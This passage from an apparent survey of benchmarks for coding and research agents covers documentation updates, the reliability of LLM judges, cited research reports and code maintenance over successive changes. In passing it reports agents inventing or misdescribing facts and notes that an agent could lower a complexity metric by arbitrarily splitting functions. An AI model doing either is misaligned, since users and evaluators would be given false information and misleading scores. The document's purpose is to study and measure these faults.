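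Documentation also seemed to help with issue resolution. On 57 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an agent's resolve rate rose from 43.9% to 52.6% when it had documentation generated by RepoAgent. That is a gain of only five tasks, so it is weak evidence at best.

SWD-Bench measures how much information the reader can retrieve, which favours documentation that describes every function, even if nobody would want to read it from start to finish. Liu and colleagues also tried question answering for their own benchmark, but found that the questions were often too broad or asked for technical details that didn't reflect what readers were trying to do.

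Whether documentation helps can also depend on what it is used for. In *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026), an agent rebuilt 29 Python libraries from documents that a language model had written about the original code. Some runs got only a statement of what the users wanted, while others also got requirements and a description of the architecture. The extra documents made no significant difference to the share of hidden tests passed (33.7% without them, 35.8% with them), but they brought the rebuilt libraries' division into modules closer to the original, raising F1 from 0.54 to 0.63. Judged by tests alone, the extra documents would have seemed nearly useless. Both pass rates might have been higher with a larger step limit, since 69% of runs used all 1,000 steps.

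### DoGBench: updating user documentation

DoGBench is the most detailed test so far of how well agents maintain user documentation. Each of its 292 items gives the agent a real open-source project and either a code change or a report that something is missing from the documentation. The agent should update the documentation in 205 items and leave it unchanged in the other 87.

Each item has its own rubric, which lists the information the update must give the reader. The update doesn't have to resemble the human version. The score is the percentage of applicable criteria that the update meets, after subtracting one from the number met for each prohibited error, such as an invented command. A critical failure caps the score at 60%. For example, an update that meets 17 of 20 applicable criteria and contains one prohibited error scores (17 − 1)/20, or 80%, but only 60% if any of its failures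 is critical.

One item comes from the version-control tool Jujutsu, which had added a type of text value that can hold arbitrary bytes. GPT-5.6 Sol described the new type correctly but didn't mention that converting such a value to ordinary text can fail. It also left one function's description out of date. Its documentation update scored 44.4.

The overall score combines the average quality of the updates, *D*, with the share of unnecessary updates avoided, *N*, as 2*DN*/(*D* + *N*). This formula, the harmonic mean, stays low if either number is low. Liu and colleagues ran seven agents once each on 117 private items:

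| Agent | Overall score | Update quality (*D*) | Unnecessary updates avoided (*N*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.3 | 34.1 | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 44.1 | 48.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 44.2 | 30.1 | 82.9% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 43.9 | 34.6 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.2 | 27.1 | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 30.8 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 28.6% |

GPT-5.5 wrote the second-best updates but came last because it edited the documentation in 25 of the 35 cases that needed no change. The top scores are so close that GPT-5.6 Sol would have come first if it had avoided one more unnecessary update.

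Avoiding unnecessary updates probably matters more in practice than in the benchmark, because about six routine pull requests need no documentation change for every one that does. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 would write about four unwanted updates for each needed one, and Opus 4.8 would write fewer than one. A few of the "no change" labels may be wrong, though, because they are based only on nobody having updated the documentation within 90 days, which people sometimes forget to do.

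Only 6.1% of the agents' audited updates contained fabricated content, but 36.6% misdescribed something real. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that version 4 of Helm, a deployment tool, uses a certain method by default for both installing and upgrading. But software first installed with version 3 keeps the old method when upgraded. In 30.1% of cases, the agent stopped at the first suitable page and missed others that the change affected. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) similarly reports no observed case of an agent checking documentation against the code.

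Gao and colleagues studied the narrower problem of spotting when a README needs an update, using 25,511 pull requests from 714 projects. Their best system found half of the pull requests in which developers had also changed the README, and 28% of its warnings were right. That percentage is low partly because fewer than 1% of pull requests include such a change. If 100 out of 10,000 did, the system would find 50 and raise false alarms on about 129, or only 1.3% of the rest. Some of the warnings counted as false alarms were also correct. Among warnings about places that developers hadn't updated at the time but edited later, the researchers judged that 21.5% had identified a real oversight (6.1% on the strictest reading).

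There is little evidence on how well the newest models write documentation. These benchmarks have no published scores for documentation written by Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The CodeWiki and RepoAgent results come from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and the CoDocBench results are older. SWE Atlas, a newer suite, has criteria for documentation but doesn't count them in its scores.

### Checking a judge against experts

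Most of these results depend on an LLM judge. To check one, an evaluator can have experts grade a sample of documents with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compare the two. Suppose they compare 100 verdicts:

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Expert: yes** | 70 | 10 |
| **Expert: no** | 8 | 12 |

The judge and the expert agree on 82 of the 100. But the expert said yes 80 times, so a judge that accepted everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

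$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

The expert's verdict is yes in 80% of cases and the judge's in 78%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would be yes in 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4% of cases and both would be no in 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4%, so $P_e$ is 0.668. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.668)/(1 − 0.668), about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. With only 100 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.69.

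The judge's overall pass rate of 78% is close to the expert's 80%, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. It accepted 8 of the 20 answers the expert rejected (40%) and 87.5% of those the expert accepted. If these rates hold for every system, a system that truly meets 80% of the criteria gets 78% and one that meets 60% gets 68.5%, so a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 9.5.

Kappa can also mislead when one verdict is rare. If both graders say yes 96 times and disagree four times, twice in each direction, they agree on 96% of verdicts but kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports this problem in real data on rule-breaking by coding agents. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one type of violation and about zero for two rare types. So it is best to publish all four counts: both yes, both no, and each direction of disagreement.

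### How well judges agree with people

In DoGBench, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the human verdict on 310 of 330 criteria (93.9%), and Claude Sonnet 5 on 301 (91.2%). One of the researchers had settled disputed human verdicts after the review, so this isn't a fully independent check. Liu and colleagues also compared the rubrics, which language models had written, with criteria that project maintainers had approved separately. The rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' criteria. The maintainers' criteria covered only 59.8% of those in the rubrics, and many of the rest were routine checks that a reviewer might not bother to write down.

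*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of yes-or-no grading, collected 2,458 human verdicts on research reports and records of coding agents' work. It doesn't cover documentation. Two groups of people agreed on 90.4% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.81. The best model judges reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 89.4% on the coding records (GPT-5.4), about the same as the human graders. Common mistakes included accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion and adding requirements that weren't there. Every tested judge was less accurate on the coding records when asked for four or five verdicts at once. Taking the majority of three to five repeated verdicts helped.

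Results for function comments are older and worse. Crupi and colleagues had nine people rate 1,163 comments from 1 to 5, and found only moderate agreement between these ratings and those of the best judge, GPT-4-turbo. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.05 between its judge and people on code summaries. The people's agreement with each other was only 0.16, so their ratings were a poor standard for evaluating the judge.

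LLM judges don't always prefer longer answers, despite their reputation for doing so. In the study by Sas and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna gave the highest ratings to Gemma 4 31B, which wrote the shortest documents. Gemma would still have come first without the marks for conciseness. The documents differed in more than length, so this isn't a clean test of length bias. A better test is to pad a document with repetition and see whether its score rises.

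Judges may also overlook padding. Liu and colleagues found that a judge flagged 3.2% of updates when asked to look for prose with little information, and 7.6% when given specific signs, such as repeated points and too many bullet points.

Models also tend to favour their own writing. In DoGBench, GPT-5.6 Sol researched the criteria and GPT-5.6 Terra gave the verdicts, and the two agents with the best update quality were also OpenAI models. Their scores may reflect this bias, or they may have written better updates. Regrading the same updates with another company's model would help settle the question, ideally with a rubric that no OpenAI model had worked on.

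## Grading research synthesis

An evaluator can check documentation against the code it describes, but in research synthesis the agent has to find its own sources, which may disagree with each other or change before anyone grades the report.

Suppose a team wants to store readings from thousands of sensors and asks an agent whether to use database A or database B. The readings will outgrow a single server within a year, and the team can't pay for software licences. The agent should compare the two databases for this workload and recommend one, citing sources.

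### The skills involved

This task takes several skills, and an agent can be good at some and bad at others. It has to find the documentation, release notes and performance tests for both databases, and judge how reliable they are. If A's developer publishes a test in which A is three times as fast, the developer may have chosen conditions that suit A. The agent then has to combine its sources, for example by multiplying the storage that each reading needs by a hosting company's price per gigabyte. Each citation should lead to a page that supports the claim. Finally, the report has to answer the question. The team has already described its needs, so a report that leaves the choice open because it depends on those needs doesn't help.

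*Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) describes choosing a technology as balancing function, quality and cost under practical constraints. It proposes also considering how well language models write code for each technology. A team that relies on coding agents might want a research report on the choice to cover this too.

### DeepResearch Bench: comparison with a reference report

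*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first benchmarks for agents that write long, cited reports. Its 100 tasks, 50 in Chinese and 50 in English, cover 22 fields. The researchers based the mix of fields on 44,019 real chatbot queries that called for in-depth research and had experts in each field write the tasks.

The benchmark grades the quality of a report with a method called RACE:

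1. A language model removes the citations from the report, because long or complicated ones can distort the grading.
2. An LLM judge reads the task and decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and a program averages the weights.
3. The judge writes specific criteria for each of these four qualities and gives each criterion a weight.
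4. The judge reads the report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion.
5. A program adds up the weighted scores for the report ($S$) and the reference ($S_{\text{ref}}$), and calculates

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{S}{S+S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A report as good as the reference scores 50, and one that earns half as many points scores 33. Du and colleagues added the reference because the judge tended to give every report a high score when it graded them one at a time. Google's Gemini Deep Research produced the references in April 2025, so a score of 50 means a report is roughly as good as that product's reports were then.

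To test RACE, the researchers had three experts grade four systems' reports on each of 50 tasks. When comparing two reports on the same task, RACE preferred the same one as the experts 71.3% of the time. Simply asking the judge for a score gave 58.9% agreement. The experts agreed with each other less often than RACE agreed with them, 68.4% of the time, but that doesn't show RACE is better than an expert, because it was compared with the experts' average scores, which are less noisy than one person's.

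### Checking whether the sources support the claims

DeepResearch Bench checks citations separately, with a method called FACT. A language model lists each factual claim in the report with the web address cited for it, and removes duplicates. A program then fetches each page, and the model decides whether the page supports the claim. The citation accuracy of a report is

$$\text{citation accuracy}=\frac{\text{cited claims that the page supports}}{\text{all cited claims}}$$

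The benchmark averages this over all the reports and counts a report with no citations as zero. Du and colleagues compared the model's decisions with people's decisions on 100 claims. The model agreed with people on 96% of the claims they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported.

These are some of the 2025 results:

| System | Report quality (RACE) | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
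| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonar Reasoning Pro had almost the same report quality but very different citation accuracy. RACE can't detect this difference because its judge's input doesn't include the citations.

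### Why coverage needs its own measure

Suppose the cited pages support 34 of the 40 cited claims in the database report. Its citation accuracy is 85%. The report recommends B because B is faster and needs less storage, but it omits that B's free edition runs on only one server, so the team would outgrow it within a year.

That fact decides the question, yet leaving it out doesn't lower the 85%, because the calculation includes only claims in the report. If the agent deleted its six unsupported claims, citation accuracy would rise to 100% and the recommendation would still be wrong.

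A supported claim can also be misleading. If the report says A is three times as fast and cites the test by A's developer, FACT will count the claim as supported. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) points out that FACT doesn't establish that a source is authoritative or that every claim is true.

To find omissions, the evaluator needs a list of what the report should contain. Coverage is the share of that list the report includes. A plain count can understate a serious omission. If the list has 20 facts and the report leaves out only the limit on B's free edition, coverage is still 95%. The evaluator should therefore give that fact a large weight or, as with the blockers in ExpertCrowd-SWE, cap the score if it is missing.

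### ResearchRubrics: criteria written by people

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted criteria of this kind. Its benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, about 26 per prompt. One person wrote each prompt and its criteria, another reviewed them, and a third made the final changes. The writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

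Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 are for essentials, and negative weights are for errors. An LLM judge decides whether the report meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all. With $m_i$ equal to 1, 0.5 or 0 for these verdicts and $w_i$ for the weights,

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here is how this could work for the database report, with invented criteria:

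| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compares both databases for the sensor workload | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Mentions that B's free edition runs on only one server | 5 | No | 0 |
| Estimates the yearly cost | 3 | Partly | 1.5 |
| Cites documentation for the current versions | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Presents a developer's own performance test as independent | −3 | Yes | −3 |

The positive weights add up to 15, so the score is 5.5/15, or 37%. A total can hide the reason for a low score, because a report may lose the same number of points by missing one essential criterion or several minor ones. Sharma and colleagues label criteria as mandatory or optional so that evaluators can look at the two groups separately.

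In the 2025 results, Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's system 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Nearly half of the failures were in combining information or in meeting requirements that the prompt didn't state but a well-informed person would expect. For example, the team never asked about editions, but the limit on B's free edition matters because of the team's budget and the amount of data.

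The judges' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of nine human experts. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 when partly met criteria counted as failures, and 0.53 to 0.57 with three possible verdicts. Some of this difference is expected, because two verdicts allow fewer ways to disagree than three. The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. For Gemini's reports, adding short examples raised macro F1 from 0.73 to 0.76, but having a language model expand the criteria lowered it from 0.76 to 0.56.

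### DRBench Pro: hundreds of criteria per report

Writing criteria by hand is slow. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generates them from Wikipedia, producing 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks, or about 306 per task. The software starts from one article and follows links up to three steps away. Claude Opus 4.8 selects the relevant links and writes a research question about the subject. Each link becomes a criterion, which the report meets if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. The agent writing the report sees only the question, not the criteria.

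The benchmark measures a report's breadth, which is how many main directions it covers, and its depth, which is how far it follows a chain of related facts. A database report that only names ten features has some breadth but little depth. It would have more depth if it explained how the database copies data between servers, what happens when a server fails, and which data could be lost. The overall score is $\sqrt{\text{breadth}\times\text{depth}}$, so a low value for either lowers it. In a check on 72 reports, this score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with expert ratings, compared with 0.60 for a plain count of the criteria met.

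Claude Opus 5 had the highest coverage of the 16 systems, at 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0%. These scores depend heavily on which model wrote the questions and criteria. When the researchers rebuilt ten tasks with Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

A long list of grading criteria can still leave out what an expert would look for. *RubricAtlas* (2026) describes a way to find missing criteria by collecting the kinds of analysis that recur across many expert reports. For instance, if most expert database comparisons discuss recovery from a server failure, the evaluator could require every comparison to discuss it.

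### Scores and successors in 2026

DeepResearch Bench II, a successor to DeepResearch Bench from the same team, came out in February 2026. It grades reports against yes-or-no criteria instead of comparing them with a reference. Each of its 132 tasks is based on an expert's article, and the researchers turned the articles' findings and analysis into 9,430 criteria. The agent may not use the original article, and a criterion scores −1 if the sentence that meets it cites that article. The highest score on the 130 public tasks is 56.1%, according to Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page.

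In September 2026 the LongCat team compared its own system with three commercial ones:

| System | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat | 55.3 | 51.4 | 79.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55.0 | 47.2 | 74.2 |
| Claude (Claude Opus 5) | 53.4 | 48.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 50.2 | 46.7 | 64.9 |

LongCat came first on all three benchmarks, though its lead on DeepResearch Bench was tiny. On the ResearchRubrics criteria for citations, however, Claude scored 67.3, LongCat 65.0 and Gemini 32.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

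The DeepResearch Bench scores in this table aren't comparable with those from 2025, because the judge has changed. In May 2026 DeepResearch Bench replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.5, after Google announced it would retire the older model. The new judge agreed with the experts on 73.0% of pairs, but it can score the same report differently from Gemini. On *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark based on real requests to Perplexity's research agent, Steel.dev puts the difference between judges at 10 to 25 points.

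### Few benchmarks ask software questions

Some benchmarks test how well models choose software, but they don't grade cited reports. *LibRec* (2025) tests whether a model can recommend a library to replace one a project already uses. *Evidence-Driven Decision Support for AI Model Selection in Research Software Engineering* (2025) has 94 cases of choosing AI models and libraries, and counts an answer as correct if its top ten suggestions include the right choice. A model could pass either test for the wrong reasons. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) has a section on software engineering, but its main benchmark example is SWE-bench.

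General research benchmarks contain some software questions. Twelve of the 101 ResearchRubrics prompts are in its Technical Documentation category, which includes comparing software architectures and using a library's documentation to fix a programming error. DRBench Pro has six tasks on software development and six on other software topics. These are too few tasks for comparing similar systems, so evaluators mostly have to use scores on general research. One multi-task suite for software engineering uses a question about solid-state batteries as its research task.

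This assumes that the systems that do best on general questions also do best on software ones. The DRBench Pro results partly support the assumption. Across the 16 systems, the rank correlation between overall coverage and coverage on software development is about 0.87. But Grok 4.5 was second overall and tied for seventh on software development, while GPT-5.6 Sol was fifth overall and second on software development. With only six tasks, some of these differences could be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues also found that agents did well on open-ended consulting questions but struggled with tasks that required technical precision.

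Evaluators who rely on general scores also assume that reports that cover a subject well tend to make sound recommendations. A report could explain the history and design of both databases in detail and still recommend the one that the team can't use. An evaluator who cares about such decisions should write some tasks with real constraints and have engineers who have run both systems list the facts that matter.

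### Outdated references, changed pages and long reports

Even a carefully written list of facts can become outdated. If B's developer lifts the one-server limit from the free edition, up-to-date reports will lose marks on the criterion about that limit. DeepResearch Bench still used its April 2025 reference reports in the September 2026 comparison. Reference reports can also hold down the scores of very good reports. If the judge gives marks out of 10 and the reference earns 8, a report that earns 9 scores 52.9 and a perfect one scores only 55.6.

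One solution is to put a date in the question. A DeepResearch Bench II task on managing investments asks only about methods up to April 2024, so later developments shouldn't change the answer. A database question could similarly name the versions to compare, but then the agent no longer has to find out which version is current. DRACO's developers instead designed a process that can keep producing new tasks from recent requests.

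Web pages can also change between the agent's visit and the grading. Suppose the agent correctly cites a price and the hosting company raises it the next day. FACT would then fetch the new page and count the claim as unsupported. Saving a copy of each page when the agent opens it would prevent this.

Some evaluations give every agent the same stored pages. FutureSearch does this in DeepResearchBench, a separate benchmark with almost the same name, according to Epoch AI. Huang and colleagues also gave seven models a fixed copy of Wikipedia from July 2026. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% with this copy and 36.5% with its own live web search. Different search tools and instructions may explain part of the gap, but the grading criteria also came from Wikipedia, which probably raised the score with the fixed copy. Using stored pages makes comparisons fairer but doesn't test how well an agent finds information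 published later.

Long reports have an advantage in most of these benchmarks because they have room to meet more criteria. In ResearchRubrics, the correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI systems, so length accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in each system's scores. Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words and Perplexity's about 1,800, and Perplexity scored lowest. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the effect came from useful extra information and how much from the judges' preference for long answers. The padding test suggested for documentation would help separate the two.

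Counts of supported citations have the same problem, so the LongCat team recommends publishing report lengths next to the counts. Even if all the extra information is correct, a team choosing a database may not want to spend half an hour reading 7,500 words. The evaluator can set a word limit in the task, which also tests whether the agent can tell which facts matter most to the decision.

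## Testing a project over many successive changes

Most of the benchmarks so far grade an agent's answer and then discard it. On a real project, each change builds on the ones before it. Suppose an agent adds an export feature by copying 200 lines of existing code, writes no test for it and doesn't update the user guide. The feature works, so it passes all the hidden tests. A month later, another agent changes the file format in one copy and misses the other. No test fails, and anyone who follows the guide gets the old format.

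### How errors add up

If an agent gets each of a project's ten changes right 95% of the time and nobody repairs its errors, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An evaluator who ran the ten changes as separate tasks would report a 95% success rate.

Self-correction changes this a great deal. Suppose that whenever the program is broken, the next step has a probability $h$ of leaving it fully working again. If $p_t$ is the chance that the program works after step $t$, then

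$$p_{t+1}=0.95\,p_t+h\,(1-p_t),\qquad p_0=1$$

With $h$ = 0.5, the program works after ten steps in about 91% of cases, and that figure barely changes with more steps. The chance that it worked after each of the ten steps is 60%. With $h$ = 0, both figures are 60%.

This calculation assumes that one step's success doesn't affect the next and that all ten changes are equally hard.

### SlopCodeBench: agents extend their own programs

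*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building programs from scratch and then extending them. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its files from the previous checkpoint, but it can't see the tests or its earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, such as its commands and output, so the agent has to choose the internal design.

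In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

Besides running tests, the researchers measure two kinds of decay. *Structural erosion* is the concentration of complexity in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each simple branch. Each function has a mass, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10:

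$$\text{mass}(f)=\text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)},\qquad \text{erosion}=\frac{\sum_{\text{CC}(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}$$

For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20 (mass 200) and ten functions of 25 lines, each with a CC of 4 (mass 20 each). Its erosion is 200/400, or 0.50. If the agent adds a feature by stretching the big function to 144 lines and a CC of 30, that function's mass becomes 360 and the program's erosion rises to 0.64. If the agent instead writes two new functions, each with 25 lines and a CC of 5, erosion falls to 0.44.

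*Verbosity* is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines in the program. It can miss some kinds of waste, such as rebuilt library functions, which may not match a pattern or duplicate anything in the program. Dobler (2026), in *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, reports that agents now write better code but rebuild existing library functions in 73% to 100% of solutions.

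These are results for six of the 15 models:

| Model | Passed all tests, old and new | Passed the new tests | Passed the core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
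| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The percentages are shares of the 196 checkpoints. The core tests cover only behaviour that the specification states or shows. No agent completed a whole problem without failing a test. In October 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page still had GPT-5.5 in first place, with 14.3%, and listed no GPT-6 or Claude 5 models.

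Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program for managing computing resources whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the shared logic into a helper function.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python repositories on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the repositories and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. Erosion rose in 53% of the repositories. Comparing final levels is more informative than comparing rates of change, because a checkpoint adds a whole set of features and a human commit may change only a few lines.

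### Does messy code make the next change harder?

In SlopCodeBench, the share of checkpoints on which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The later checkpoints may be harder, so this doesn't settle whether the accumulated changes caused the drop.

A prompting experiment gives some evidence that clean structure does not greatly improve test results within eight checkpoints. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints on which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. That share should have risen if clean structure helped much, unless the instruction also interfered with the model's work on the task.

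Agents can keep erosion very low if they get measurements of it. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents that received reports on their code's complexity kept erosion at or below 0.022 at every SlopCodeBench checkpoint, far below the average for the human repositories. They revised 87% to 94% of the functions the reports flagged. But an agent can also lower measured erosion by cutting a long function into arbitrary pieces, which wouldn't make the program easier to extend.

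*SWE-CI* (2026) defines maintainability as whether later changes to the code work. To measure this fairly, an evaluator has to separate the effect of the earlier code from the difficulty of the later changes.

### SWE-Maintain: the same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests its title question by running each later task twice. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. In one run the agent starts from the developers' code at that point, and in the other it starts from its own earlier changes. Both runs use the same task, model and hidden tests.

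They tested five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On average, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they started from their own code. When the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. Nearly all of that gap came from cases in which the agent's code was already failing earlier tests:

| State of the agent's own code before the task | Tasks | Resolved from the developers' code | Resolved from the agent's code |
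| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| **All** | **1,996** | **33.6%** | **19.6%** |

The 1.9% is low partly by definition, since an agent that starts with a failing test must fix it as well as complete the new task. But agents also did worse on the new task alone, by 7.6 points. In one sequence from a library that reads patch files, Claude Code running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a function that accepts a patch as text. Its version dropped the line endings and failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed again.

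Some of the inherited failures may be unfair to the agent. In 26% of them, the test failed because a name was missing or a function took different inputs, which can happen when a test is written for the developers' own design. When the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, the disadvantage on the new task was smaller, at 4.4 points, so these mismatches don't explain all of it.

When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly broken behaviour rather than code that is hard to work with. This is convincing for the short sequences and small projects they studied, where the median repository has 1,744 lines of Python and no agent built on more than two of its own changes. Thillen and colleagues point to larger projects in which structure seems to have mattered.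 Agents building a web browser stalled on their own codebase, and another team of agents produced a 100,000-line C compiler that worked but was rigid and inefficient. These are single cases without a comparison group.

SWE-Maintain also gives a rough value for $h$ in the ten-step example. If agents fully repair a broken program in only 1.9% of steps, the chance that it works after ten steps is 63%, barely above the 60% without any repair. The agents in SWE-Maintain had little opportunity to do better because they never saw the failing tests.

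Assuming that steps are independent is too pessimistic here. OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Luna solved 52% of the first tasks, and 44.5% of the later ones when it started from the developers' code. If the steps were independent, it would succeed throughout about 10% of the sequences (0.52 × 0.445²), but it did so in 24%. This is probably because some projects are consistently easy or hard across their steps.

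### SWE-Milestone: longer sequences

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows seven open-source projects through much longer sequences of 9 to 23 milestones each, 98 in total. A milestone is a group of related commits that together add one capability, changing 27.4 files on average. The agent works in the same copy of the project throughout, and new milestones become available as it finishes the ones they depend on.

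The score for a milestone combines recall, the share of the new tests that the agent gets to pass, with precision, which falls when it breaks old ones:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{fixed}+1}{\text{fixed}+\text{broken}+1}$$

If an agent gets 9 of 10 new tests to pass and breaks 10 old ones, its recall is 0.9 and its precision is 10/20, or 0.5. The score is their harmonic mean, 0.64.

Models scored above 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code. When they had to build on their own work, the best score was 38.0%, for Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but they also kept breaking old ones. An early fault could make tests fail at many later milestones, so a later failure was not necessarily a new mistake.

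Agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests did worst. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current scores may well be higher.

### SWE-EVO: a whole release in one task

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) combines many changes into a single task. The agent gets one version of a Python project and the release notes for the next, and has to make all the changes between the two versions. There are 48 tasks from seven projects. The human solutions change an average of 20.9 files and 610 lines, and an average of 874 tests check each result.

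GPT-5.2 resolved 22.9% of the tasks with the SWE-agent harness, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.4, resolved 25.0%. Le and colleagues call this the best result, but their results table lists 39.6% for GLM-4.7 with SWE-agent, although the same model resolved 4.2% with OpenHands. The 39.6% figure is doubtful because it means 19 solved tasks. According to the difficulty analysis, no combination of model and harness solved about 64% of the tasks, which leaves only about 17 that were solved at all.

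With 48 tasks, the 95% interval around a score of 25% runs from about 15% to 39%, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

SWE-EVO tests whether an agent can coordinate many changes. The tasks that no system solved combined an average of 14.8 pull requests, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. But the agent starts from human-written code and gets all the requirements at once, so it never has to extend a design it made before seeing later requirements.

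### Where each step starts and when to score it

An evaluator who wants to test a sequence of changes has two main decisions to make, and each combination reveals something different:

| | Score every step | Score only the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Continue from the agent's code** | When errors enter and how long they last | Whether the finished program works, including any repairs |
| **Reset to a reference after each step** | How well the agent makes each change to sound code | Only the last change, because each reset erases the earlier ones |

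Continuing from the agent's code is closer to real use, but the results are harder to interpret. A chance error at the second step can cause failures in the next eight, so an evaluator needs several runs of each sequence to compare two models. Resetting the code before each step measures each step separately and shows which kinds of change the agent finds hard. Running both versions, as Pan and colleagues did, costs about twice as much, but it is the only way to tell how much of the agent's difficulty comes from its own earlier work.

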